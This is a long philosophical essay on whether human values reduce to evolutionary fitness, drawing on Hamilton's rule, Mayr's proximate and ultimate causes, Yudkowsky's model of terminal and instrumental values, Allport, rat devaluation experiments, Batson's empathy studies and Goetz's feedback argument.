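# Are human values reducible to evolutionary fitness? Instrumental and terminal values in people

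## The claim and the four things it can mean

Most people would say that they value some things for their own sake, such as friendship or the welfare of their children. Philosophers call these terminal values, and call a value instrumental when a person holds it only as a means to something else. According to a familiar argument from evolution, natural selection made human beings and preserves only what helps them reproduce, so reproduction must be their only terminal value, and whatever else they seem to value for its own sake must really be a means to it.

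A parent who learns that a son is gay might say, "I only want my child to be happy." This wish seems to have nothing to do with reproduction, and may even work against it if gay men have fewer children on average than straight men do. A sceptic might reply that the wish must still serve reproduction. Perhaps a son who stays close to his family will help raise his sister's children, or perhaps the wish comes from a general habit of parental care that helped the parent's ancestors reproduce. The first suggestion concerns what the parent's attitude achieves now and the second concerns what similar attitudes achieved long ago, but neither describes what the parent wants.

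### Selection, fitness and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection happens when members of a population differ in some trait, offspring tend to inherit the difference, and the difference causes bearers of one variant to leave more surviving offspring than bearers of another. The more prolific variant then becomes more common. Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or a gene variant to later generations, in surviving descendants or copies. Because fitness is about expected rather than actual contribution, two identical twins had the same fitness even if lightning killed one at age ten, before he could have children.

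An organism can also affect later generations through its relatives. A gene that disposes its bearer to help a sister may spread even though the bearer has fewer offspring as a result, because the sister may well carry a copy of the same gene. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Biological Altruism* defines r as the probability that the two share genes at a given place in the genome that are copies of a single gene in a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins.

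Suppose that a woman nurses a sick relative for a year. As a result, she has on average one fewer child, and the relative has on average three more. If the relative is her full sister, the weighted benefit is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the woman's loss of 1, so selection favours the disposition to help. If the relative is a cousin, the weighted benefit is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and selection works against it. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children for selection to favour helping.

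The woman doesn't need to do this calculation or know anything about genes. Many birds feed whatever young they find in their nests. These are usually their own offspring, but cuckoos exploit the habit by laying their eggs there. Biologists can use Hamilton's rule to predict which dispositions will spread, but it doesn't describe what, if anything, the helper is thinking.

Inclusive fitness is fitness extended to include these effects on relatives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, return to Hamilton's own definition, which starts with an individual's offspring, removes the effects of help or harm from its particular neighbours, and adds the individual's own effects on those neighbours' offspring, each weighted by relatedness. Removing the neighbours' effects prevents double counting. If a bird helps its parents to breed and later receives help itself,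 the extra chicks it has because of that later help count toward the helpers' inclusive fitness rather than its own.

Wild and West call it an "incredibly useful approximation" that selection leads organisms to appear as if someone had designed them to maximise their inclusive fitness. Both "approximation" and "as if" are important qualifications. Some biologists also dispute whether inclusive fitness is the right quantity. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed a rival, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the help and harm that an individual receives, but Wild and West argue that this measure does not by itself predict the direction of selection. Biologists could settle this dispute without learning what the parent of a gay son wants, because it concerns only what organisms appear designed to do.

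### Preferences, and two ways of explaining them

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more, and so to be inclined to choose it when both are available. Economists often infer preferences from choices alone, but the same choice can come from different states of mind. A woman walking to Main Street may enjoy the walk, or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, she may want an espresso and believe that Main Street has the best espresso bar in town. In the second case, her desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, because it comes from her desire for coffee and her belief about where to find it. An observer who only sees her walk cannot tell which case it is.

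There is also more than one way to explain a preference, such as the taste for sugar. According to *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006), sweetness is attractive because it signals calories and because sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Ancestors who liked sweet food therefore ate better. Comparisons across ages and species fit this account. Newborns already respond with pleasure to sweet tastes, and *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025) reports the general belief that this draws them to breast milk. Cats, which live on meat, are indifferent to sugar. One of the genes for their sweet receptor no longer works, and several other meat-eating species have lost the same gene independently, as *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* notes.

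A particular child reaches for a biscuit because the child likes the taste and has learned that biscuits have it. *Natural Sweetness and Bioactivity* (2025) points to the brain's dopamine reward system as part of a possible mechanism behind people's continued appetite for sugar. The child need not think about calories. This explanation is compatible with the one about ancestors, and a full account of the child's behaviour includes both.

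The zoologist Ernst Mayr gave the distinction its standard form in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). "Proximate" causes act on an individual during its life, while "ultimate" causes lie in the history of selection behind it. Mayr thought biologists had wasted a good deal of energy by confusing the two. In one of his examples, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb countered with Gudernatsch's finding that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any time, even in the youngest animals. Both could be right, since Loeb was explaining what sets off the growth and the earlier writers were asking why frogs have such a process at all. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen refined the distinction into four questions, which Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, lists as a trait's mechanism,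 its development in the individual, its evolutionary history and its adaptive significance.

Mayr's word "ultimate" has caused trouble ever since. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping "ultimate cause" because biologists use it for both historical causes and adaptive functions, and Mayr himself, as Nesse records, came to prefer "evolutionary explanations". Another reason to drop the term when studying human values is that philosophers use "ultimate desire" for what a person wants for its own sake. A biologist who says that reproduction is the ultimate cause of parental love is talking about ancestors, but a listener can easily take this to mean that parents ultimately want to reproduce. "Evolutionary explanation" and "psychological explanation" are safer terms. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) complain, in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate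 distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, that parts of the specialist literature on human behaviour also confuse the two kinds of explanation.

### Origin, behaviour, motive and authority

When the sceptic insists that the parent's wish "must serve reproduction", the sentence can express any of four claims.

The origin claim is a historical one, that natural selection explains why people have the values they have. It is true if people inherit dispositions to form these values, and if the dispositions spread because their bearers contributed more to later generations than others did. The taste for sugar is a very good example, and it also shows that the origin claim implies little about present conduct. Antifreeze contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous, and *The Human Sweet Tooth* attributes a large proportion of accidental fatal poisonings in dogs to it. Selection can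 explain why a dog likes sweet things, but drinking antifreeze does not maximise the dog's fitness. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026), a strong preference for sweetness helped people when food was scarce and now leads to overeating, obesity and diabetes. The effect on fitness is harder to judge in people than in the dog, since diabetes often develops after people have had their children.

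The behaviour claim is that people's choices in fact maximise their inclusive fitness. It is true if people always choose an option with the highest expected inclusive fitness of those available. A weaker version would require only that choices come close to this on average. A researcher could in principle test the claim by counting children, nieces and nephews, without asking anyone about their reasons.

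For the same reason, the behaviour claim can hold even when people want something other than fitness. Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire flew south on the night of 25 August. The bird eats insects and would have starved there in winter, and it had inherited a constitution that responds to the right cues. The shortening days had made it ready to leave, and a mass of cold air arrived that night. The warbler did what its fitness required, but as *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* notes, we can explain its flight without crediting it with a goal of fitness or reproduction. People do have goals, but these can also differ from the effects that selection favoured. A father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort a crying baby may be doing the best possible thing for his inclusive fitness, but he wants the baby to stop being miserable, and perhaps to get some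 sleep himself.

The motive claim is about that father's mind. It is that people ultimately want to reproduce, and that their other values are means to this. Phil Goetz, a writer on the forum LessWrong, has defended a closely related claim, that everything people consciously value is instrumental to reproductive success. For the motive claim to be true, people would have to be motivated by a desire for descendants, whether or not they were aware of it, and their other desires would have to depend on it through beliefs about what leads to descendants. We can at least imagine testing this. Suppose the parent of the gay son becomes convinced that his happiness will never add a child to the family, whether his own or his sister's. If the parent wanted his happiness only as a means, the wish should fade, much as the woman loses interest in Main Street when she hears that the espresso bar has closed.

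Even if the motive claim were true, it would not settle how much weight anyone should give to reproduction. Imagine a fertility doctor who wants descendants above everything else and secretly uses his own sperm to father dozens of his patients' children. The motive claim is true of him, but his patients still have a complaint, and he cannot answer it by describing his desire more accurately or explaining how he came to have it.

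To answer them, he would need something like the authority claim, which has two versions. One is that human values deserve no deference because they came from natural selection. The other is that only reproduction deserves deference, because it is what selection was "for". Either version would need a premise about what makes a value worth respecting, and a history of selection does not provide one. The two are also hard to reconcile, because if an origin in natural selection discredits a value, it discredits the desire for descendants too.

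Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true without another. For example, a couple who want children more than anything, but spend ten fertile years on a treatment that doesn't work, fit the motive claim but not the behaviour claim.

### Influence and full reduction

Hardly anyone who accepts evolution denies that selection has influenced human values, but this is a modest claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Hamilton wrote of a gene that "causes" altruism, he meant a gene that makes altruistic behaviour more probable to some degree. Upbringing and imitation can also matter a great deal.

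"Fully reducible" means that nothing is left over. As a claim about origins, it means that selection explains the whole content of a value, and culture and accident explain none of it. As a claim about behaviour, it means that people choose one option over another exactly when its expected inclusive fitness is higher. As a claim about motives, it means that no one has any terminal value except reproduction. These claims are universal, so one clear exception is enough to refute any of them, whereas one clear case is enough to establish the modest claim of some influence. The sceptic who says that the parent's wish *must* serve reproduction is making a universal claim, but evidence that parents generally favour their own children, however good, supports only the modest one.

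Selection can shape an attachment without fixing its object, as a comparison of two birds described by Mayr shows. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest without ever seeing another young cowbird, but seeks them out once it is independent. A newly hatched goose follows the first moving thing it can and treats it as its parent. Selection explains the cowbird's choice of company fairly completely. It also explains the goose's capacity to become attached and the limits on when and how this happens, but explaining why a particular goose follows a man in rubber boots also requires knowing that he was there. A parent's wish for a gay son's happiness could be like either bird's attachment. If it is like the goose's, part of its explanation lies in the parent's own life, including what the parent has learned about gay people and the experience of knowing this particular son.

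## What makes a value terminal in a person

A parent who wants a gay son's happiness might want it for its own sake or as a means to something else, however the desire arose. People use the word "want" for both. A man with a sick sister may say that he wants her to live and that he wants to give her penicillin, but he would stop wanting to give it to her if he learned that it would kill her. The example comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which uses a simple mathematical model of a decision-maker to separate the two kinds of wanting.

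### Wants, beliefs and the worth of an act

The model starts with a list of possible outcomes and a list of possible actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the decision-maker wants it. A probability function gives, for each action, how likely the decision-maker thinks each outcome would be. The worth of an action A, which decision theorists call its expected utility, follows from these:

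EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

For each possible action, the decision-maker multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action and adds up the results. The decision-maker then takes the action with the highest total.

Yudkowsky gives the sister's survival a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. Her brother thinks that she has a 0.9 chance of surviving with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. So

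EU(give penicillin) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

EU(withhold penicillin) = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3

and he wants to give her the drug. Now suppose that a laboratory report convinces him that her infection is resistant to penicillin, so that her chance is 0.3 either way. Both actions are now worth 0.3, and he has no reason to prefer the injection. Her survival still has a utility of 1. If the report recommends a different antibiotic, he will want that one instead, and if he comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he will fight to keep it away from her.

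In this model, a person's terminal values are whatever their utility function assigns utility to directly. Something has instrumental value because of what the person believes it leads to, so it can lose that value when their beliefs change, even if their utility function stays the same.

The simplest version of the model has no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear once a person plans in steps, as when a woman heads for Main Street because she wants an espresso. Yudkowsky regards them as shortcuts in calculation, which sensible people abandon when the shortcut fails. Getting into a car is usually a good way to reach the shops, but nobody would rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in.

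The variety of things people pursue is no evidence against a single underlying desire for descendants. A creature that wanted only to maximise its inclusive fitness would still eat, because it would know that starving animals leave no young. It could also court a mate, keep up friendships and nurse a sick child for the same reason. Yudkowsky notes that people sometimes mistakenly imagine that such a creature would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating.

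Real people do not have tidy utility functions. Yudkowsky doubts that the brain clearly distinguishes terminal from instrumental values, and he describes sorting them out as error-prone "cognitive archaeology". The model still clarifies what it means to call a value terminal.

### Values that lose

Yudkowsky rejects defining a terminal value as something a person wants whatever its consequences. He says that if saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while, but he wouldn't give her the penicillin that would save her. Under that definition, her life would be merely an instrumental value, since he wants to save it only if the Earth survives.

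The model avoids this because an outcome is a whole course of events, including everything in it that the person cares about. Suppose the brother gives 1,000 to the survival of the Earth and adds 1 if his sister recovers. An outcome in which she recovers and the black hole arrives scores 1, and one in which she dies and the Earth survives scores 1,000, so he lets her die. But he would prefer an outcome in which she recovers and the Earth survives, because it scores 1,001. He adds the extra 1 for her sake, regardless of what her recovery leads to.

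A terminal value can therefore be weak, and other values can outweigh it nearly every time. A mother might stay away from her son's wedding because she fears her own father will disown the whole family, and still want her son's happiness for its own sake. Her absence shows only that she wanted something else more.

### Valuing something and its being good

Philosophers also use words like "intrinsic" and "final" to describe what is good rather than what somebody wants. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1996; first published in 1983) separates two contrasts that earlier writers had treated as one. We value final goods for their own sakes and instrumental goods for the sake of something else. Intrinsic goods have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods get theirs from another source.

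Philosophers traditionally assumed that to value something for its own sake is to value it for its internal properties, according to Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999). The counterexamples are mostly objects with a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) mentions the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks may be good for its own sake. An identical pen from the same box would not be, so if Kagan is right, the value depends on something outside the pen. Some philosophers dispute such examples and hold that a thing's value for its own sake always depends on its internal properties.

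Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, distinguishes the ways things have value from the ways people value them. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew what it could do, so it had instrumental value even though nobody valued it. A miser, in Langton's view, makes a mistake because he values money for its own sake when it has only instrumental value.

Whether a value is terminal for a person depends only on how the person values the thing, not on whether the thing is good in itself. A miser's love of money can be as terminal as a mother's love of her child. A parent may want a son's happiness for its own sake, but that does not make his happiness good in itself, and someone who believed it was good in itself could still want it only as a means.

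Langton also finds a gap in Korsgaard's scheme. In one example, a man called Rudolph values his wedding ring neither for its own sake nor for its effects, but for its association with his marriage. A parent might keep a child's first shoes for a similar reason. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) suggests asking whether such an object is of ultimate concern or contributes value to something larger. The parent's ultimate concern is presumably the child.

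Actions can also matter as part of something larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire describes someone who is kept awake by a drunken reveller and wants to resist the urge to yell at him. One reason might be that the reveller would respond by throwing rocks at the window, which makes self-restraint a means of protecting it. Another might be a desire to be civil and tolerant, in which case keeping quiet is itself civil behaviour rather than a means to it. Philosophers call the desire to keep quiet for this second reason a realizer desire. Similarly, a father may want to invite his son's boyfriend to dinner as an instance of treating his son well. His wish still depends on a belief, so it would fade if he discovered that his son dreaded the dinner, but his concern for his son would remain.

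The same article points out that a person can want something both instrumentally and terminally. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. When people call a desire instrumental, they normally mean that it is merely instrumental and would disappear without the further end. So a sceptic who shows that a parent benefits from a child's happiness has not shown that the parent wants it only for that benefit.

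### Means that become ends

John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it will buy, but some come to want it for itself. Their desire to have it becomes stronger than their desire to use it, and keeps growing as their desires for the things it could buy fade. Mill thought that virtue had a similar history. People originally have no motive to be virtuous except that virtue brings pleasure and protects them from pain, but by association they can come to love it for itself.

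These examples were awkward for Mill, who also held that people desire only happiness as an end. He answered that when people love money or virtue for itself, it has become part of their happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore said that Mill's admissions were in "naked and glaring contradiction" with his argument. By happiness Mill meant pleasure and the absence of pain, and a pile of coins isn't part of a feeling. If "part of happiness" means only that the miser wants the coins for themselves and is pleased to have them, then Mill's thesis no longer rules anything out. Someone who says that a son's happiness is "part of" a parent's reproductive success faces the same difficulty, unless they can say what would be different if it were not.

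Mill's observation holds despite the problem with his theory. Something a person first wanted as a means can become an end within their lifetime, so evidence about a value's origin doesn't settle whether it is instrumental or terminal now.

The psychologist Gordon Allport made this into a general principle in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), which argued against theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts, such as the theory that a collector of bric-a-brac gets his enthusiasm from the parental instinct. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but thought they then become independent, as a tree no longer draws nourishment from its seed. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, but still longs for the sea. Another is a woman who has a child unwillingly. At first she looks after him because she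 fears the law and what the neighbours would say, or because she hopes he will support her in old age. Gradually she comes to love him, and years later she stands by him even though he is a criminal who drains her savings and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him.

If Allport's account of the mother is right, her devotion has outlasted her original reasons for it. All his cases show that behaviour can outlast its first cause, but only some of them show a new terminal value. Alongside the mother and the sailor, he cites an alcoholic's cravings, nervous tics, stammering, and an experiment in which rats were still scratching their ears a month after an irritant had been applied, when a microscope showed no irritation left. Nobody would say that the rats valued scratching for its own sake, or that a man with a stammer wants to stammer.

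A rival psychologist, William McDougall, asked why, if a means could turn into a motive, people don't acquire an ever stronger urge to walk or get dressed as they become practised at both. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while they are still perfecting it. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and loses interest once it is easy. Science, art and love can hold people's interest for a lifetime because nobody ever finishes them. This answer fits the scientist better than the mother, who doesn't seem to be trying to complete anything.

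### Is there a real distinction?

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and the nature of goals, has argued that the distinction between instrumental and terminal values is confused. He compares it to sorting genes into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which the instrumental genes carry from one generation to the next. No genes are actually terminal, but the label can still lead to correct predictions. Plants almost never lose or change their genes for chlorophyll, and if we call these genes terminal, we correctly predict that other genes will evolve in ways that help to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes persist because they came early and later genes evolved to work with them, so it is now very difficult to replace them without breaking everything that depends on them.

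Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. Children begin with a few simple wants and adopt strategies for satisfying them. The strategies become goals, which need further strategies, and the later goals come to constrain the earlier ones. On this view, we can describe a person completely by saying which goals constrain which others and which are easy to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

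This is a plausible account of how people acquire values, and it agrees with Mill and Allport. But it doesn't explain why many people do a job for forty years without coming to love it, or why some fall in love with a thing the first time they try it, before it has been useful for anything. More importantly, the phrase "easy to replace" reintroduces the distinction between instrumental and terminal values. If someone wants to eat spinach only because they think it is healthy, their want rests on a mistake if it isn't, and they will stop eating it when they find out. Someone who simply likes the taste of chocolate has no such belief that could turn out to be false. This difference exists regardless of which want came first.

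Ngo's argument makes it less likely that every value is either purely instrumental or purely terminal. One reader who replied to him compared goals to the staff of a company. A manager hires people for a purpose and can dismiss them when they stop serving it, but some become hard to dismiss and eventually have a say in what the company is for. Friendship with a useful colleague might be at any stage of this process. But Ngo's argument does not support the view that people ultimately want only to reproduce, because if no goal is fundamental, the desire for descendants isn't either.

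### Breaking the link in rats

If instrumental wants depend on beliefs, we can test whether a want is instrumental by changing the belief. Psychologists have done something like this with animals, which can't tell us their reasons. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then put each rat off one of the foods by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

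Rats pressed the lever less if they had learned to dislike the food they had worked for than if they had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. The rats also hadn't learned that pressing now brought something nasty, because during the test it brought nothing. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. They seem to have been pressing as a means to the food.

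More training can change this result. Adams reported in 1982 that spoiling the food reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), however, found in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* that their animals' behaviour still depended on the value of the reward after long training. When pressing does persist after the food is spoiled, psychologists call it a habit rather than a sign that the rats value pressing for its own sake. The sight of the lever triggers the press, whether or not the rat still has any use for the food.

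A habit can look like a terminal value, because both survive the loss of the original purpose. Mill remarked that we may "will from habit what we no longer desire", as when someone sets out for work on a Saturday by mistake. But when the usual action becomes impossible, people look for another way to pursue a terminal value, and they don't do this for a mere habit. A woman who loves music will borrow a piano when hers breaks, or take up singing, while someone who merely has the habit of sitting down at the piano after supper will not go to that trouble. Similarly, a parent's regular Sunday phone calls are weak evidence of what the parent wants, but finding a new way to help when a son stops answering the phone is much better evidence.

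An instrumental want can also survive when it shouldn't. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, confirmed an earlier finding about rats trained to press for food while they were hungry. Making the rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed in a test without food, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Apparently a rat has to learn by eating that pellets are less enjoyable on a full stomach, and until then it acts on an out-of-date estimate. A person who accepts a piece of news may likewise take some time to feel its consequences, so if a want persists for a day after the news, that is very weak evidence that the want is terminal.

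### Batson and the woman receiving shocks

The best-known attempt to break such a link in people concerns a different theory, psychological egoism, which holds that people ultimately care only about their own pleasure or peace of mind. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who says that a mother helps her son because believing that he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she still did what she valued most.

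Yudkowsky answers that the philosopher has confused the worth of an act with the worth of an outcome. In his model, every decision-maker takes the act with the highest expected utility, whether the utility function rewards a son's life, personal comfort or anything else. Saying that the mother did what she valued most is therefore true but uninformative. If she cared only about her own state of mind, she would be indifferent between her son surviving and her falsely believing that he had. This refutes the argument that people must be selfish because they act on their own wants, but showing that any particular person is unselfish requires evidence.

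In 1981 the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues published *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, which describes an experiment designed to test whether people help others for the sufferer's sake or to relieve their own distress. People often feel bad when they see someone suffer, and helping can relieve both the sufferer and the onlooker. An onlooker who wants only to feel better should be just as happy to leave if leaving is easy, while one who wants the suffering to stop should help whether or not leaving is easy.

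The researchers asked 44 women students to watch another student, "Elaine", over what they took to be closed-circuit television. She was really an actor on videotape. Elaine was trying to do a memory task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. She was visibly suffering, and explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her react badly to shocks. The experimenter then asked the observer whether she would be willing to take Elaine's place. For half of the students, escape was easy, because they had to watch only the first two trials and could then leave. The others would have to watch all the remaining trials if they refused. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the researchers also showed each of them a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with answers that were either very similar to her own or very different. There were 11 students in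 each of the four groups, and the proportions who offered to take the shocks were:

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The students who felt little in common with Elaine behaved much as an egoist would predict. Seven of 11 helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only two of 11 helped when they could leave. Ease of escape made no such difference among students who thought she was like them, and ten of 11 helped even when they could have gone home. A second experiment in the same paper used a placebo pill to influence how students interpreted their feelings. When escape was easy, 83% of those who thought they felt mainly empathy offered to help, compared with 33% of those who thought they felt mainly distress.

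The groups were small, but the more serious objections concern what the students expected. The sympathetic students may have expected to think about Elaine all evening, so leaving wouldn't have been an escape for them. In 2009 Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt strong empathy were still willing to help.

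Another egoist reply is that empathy makes people expect to feel guilty if they refuse to help. Batson's group later gave participants good excuses for refusing, such as telling them that most other people had said no, and empathic participants still tended to help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that what looks like concern for another person is really a sense of oneness with them, so the helper is in a way helping herself. When they controlled for this sense of oneness, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help. Their argument is harder to answer by experiment because it depends partly on whether wanting to help someone in whom I see myself counts as selfish. Counting it as selfish would mean that much of what most people call love is selfish too.

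The experiments make simple versions of egoism much less plausible, particularly the claim that people help only to stop an unpleasant feeling. They can't rule out every version, because each experiment excludes only one or two private benefits and an egoist can always suggest another. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reached this conclusion in 1998 and turned to an evolutionary argument that parents would look after their children more reliably if they cared about them for the children's own sake.

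### The broken-link test

If a person wants X only as a means to Y, the desire for X should disappear once they believe that X will not lead to Y and have had time to take this in. If they still want X, and look for new ways to get it when the old ones fail, then X was not merely a means to Y.

The claim that people ultimately want descendants is easier to test in this way than egoism, because it names a single end. If a parent still wants a son to be happy after losing all hope that his happiness will lead to descendants, an egoist could say that the parent ultimately wants peace of mind. But that explanation would contradict the claim that the parent ultimately wants descendants.

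The sceptic might answer that the desire for descendants is unconscious. But even an unconscious desire needs beliefs to direct a parent towards one action rather than another. The sceptic could add that the parent unconsciously believes the son's happiness will somehow produce grandchildren, and that no news can change this belief. This would protect the theory from the test, but only by making it predict the same things we would expect if the parent simply loved the son.

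A desire that disappears is harder to interpret than one that survives. Suppose a woman ends a twenty-year friendship when she finds out that her friend has been lying to her. She may have cared about him for his own sake, with an affection that could not survive the discovery, so it would be strange to conclude that she had wanted him only as a source of accurate information. One way to tell whether a desire is terminal is to offer a substitute. A woman who goes to Main Street only for the espresso will be content with another bar that makes it equally well, but the woman who has lost her friend will not feel better if someone introduces her to an honest stranger.

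## From being shaped by selection to aiming at reproduction

Defenders of the motive claim seldom reach it by studying what people want. They start from the origin claim, with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection built people's motives.
2. It kept the motives that raised fitness and removed those that lowered it.
3. The real goal of a system is whatever feedback corrects it towards.
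4. So reproduction is people's only terminal value, and everything else they want is a means to it.

The first two premises are roughly true. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, divide the results of evolution into adaptations, by-products of adaptations and random effects, so some motives may exist without ever having raised anyone's fitness. A few such motives would make the word "only" in the conclusion too strong, but a defender could accept that. The main problem is the third premise, which has to infer what a living person wants from what happened to their ancestors.

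### Goetz's feedback argument

Phil Goetz made the strongest informal version of the argument in an exchange with other LessWrong readers. He was criticising plans to have an AI work out human values and extend them into the future, which he doubted anyone could do. He said that a system's terminal values are whatever the system is optimising, which depends on what provides the feedback, not on anyone's point of view. We can tell that a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, for example, because it turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it. In humans, Goetz argued, the feedback is reproductive success. People's tastes and ideals vary, and over many generations the variants that left more descendants have replaced the others. He concluded that everything people consciously value is instrumental.

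Goetz said that people maximise fitness only in the way that any optimisation method maximises a complicated function, "unreliably, slowly, not always moving in the right direction". He also granted that some human dispositions no longer raise fitness at all, so people who use birth control are not counterexamples to his view. How often people's choices do raise fitness bears on the behaviour claim.

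One reader replied that only minds have terminal values, and natural selection has no mind. Fitness determines which variants spread, but it is not a goal that selection has. If Goetz only means that human values are instrumental "from the point of view of evolution", then he is using "instrumental" in a new sense, in which a mother's love can be instrumental even though she loves her child for the child's own sake. His conclusion would then be true but much less interesting, because it would no longer conflict with what the mother says about herself.

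The same reader also asked why the search for the real goal should stop at selection. Selection is a product of physics, and the reader suggested that a more basic process underlies it, the tendency of entropy (roughly, disorder) to increase. If the deepest cause of a system determines its goal, then people ultimately value entropy.

Goetz answered that the relevant level is the one where feedback occurs, which is reproduction, and that depth is irrelevant. He added that humans, if anything, reduce entropy in their surroundings.

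This is a good answer to the regress. Selection retains some variants and loses others because of their effects on reproduction, and nothing comparable retains organisms for producing entropy. But if feedback is what matters, Goetz has to say which system receives it. A thermostat responds to the temperature of the room. Selection changes how common gene variants are in a population, but it doesn't correct individuals. A man who devotes his life to fishing and has no children receives no error signal. He goes on liking fishing, and the next generation contains fewer copies of his genes.

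Dog breeding illustrates the gap. For generations, breeders kept the Labradors that were best at retrieving shot birds, so feedback from hunters who wanted food shaped the breed. The third premise implies that a Labrador's only terminal value is that hunters eat. But a Labrador will repeatedly fetch a stick for someone who has no use for it, and we have no reason to think it mistakenly believes the stick will help feed them.

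Individuals do receive feedback, through learning. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how brains came to learn from reward signals, such as the pleasure of fatty food, that reliably accompanied reproduction in the past. An animal that enjoys fat will learn which prey is tastiest without foreseeing that a well-fed child is more likely to survive the winter. If we apply Goetz's criterion to the animal, the feedback corrects it towards tasty food. The criterion yields reproduction only if we have already chosen to apply it to the lineage.

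Even if selection set people's goals directly, it might not give them a single goal. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the genes in one body can spread by different routes, so no outcome is best for all of them. Children inherit their mitochondria, the structures that release energy in cells, from their mothers. A mitochondrial gene therefore can't spread through a son's children, whereas most of a mother's other genes spread as well through a son's children as through a daughter's. A woman whose goals were set this way would have at least two, and her sons would be worth less for one than for the other.

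Another reader defended Goetz with an argument that doesn't rely on feedback. People trade off values such as truth, justice and equality. To compare two instrumental values, a person needs a further value that ranks the options, and inclusive fitness could be that value. The reply was that a person can simply weigh terminal values against each other, as the brother in Yudkowsky's model weighs his sister's recovery against the survival of the Earth. Even if people did need a single standard for all their choices, it would take a separate argument to show that the standard was reproduction rather than pleasure, which has always been the more popular candidate.

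To tell whether a value is terminal, it is safer to ask whether the desire depends on a belief about what its object leads to than whether the person cares how the desire came about. A parent's love doesn't depend on such a belief, since a parent can read a book about natural selection and go on caring about the children exactly as before. Goetz's critic also suggested the second test, giving the example of someone in love who doesn't care how the brain produces the feeling. But a woman who had loved her husband for his own sake might be horrified to learn that her love was the effect of a drug he had been putting in her tea.

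### Adaptation-executers

Tooby, an anthropologist, and Cosmides, a psychologist, explain why the third premise is so tempting. Some animals, including people, contain goal-seeking mechanisms, which represent a state of the world and regulate behaviour until that state comes about. Evolution also involves feedback, which looks rather like goal-seeking when biologists describe it in shorthand. This resemblance makes it easy to commit what Tooby and Cosmides call a "seductive error", which is to treat the two as a single process and conclude that, since evolution maximises fitness, organisms are trying to maximise it too.

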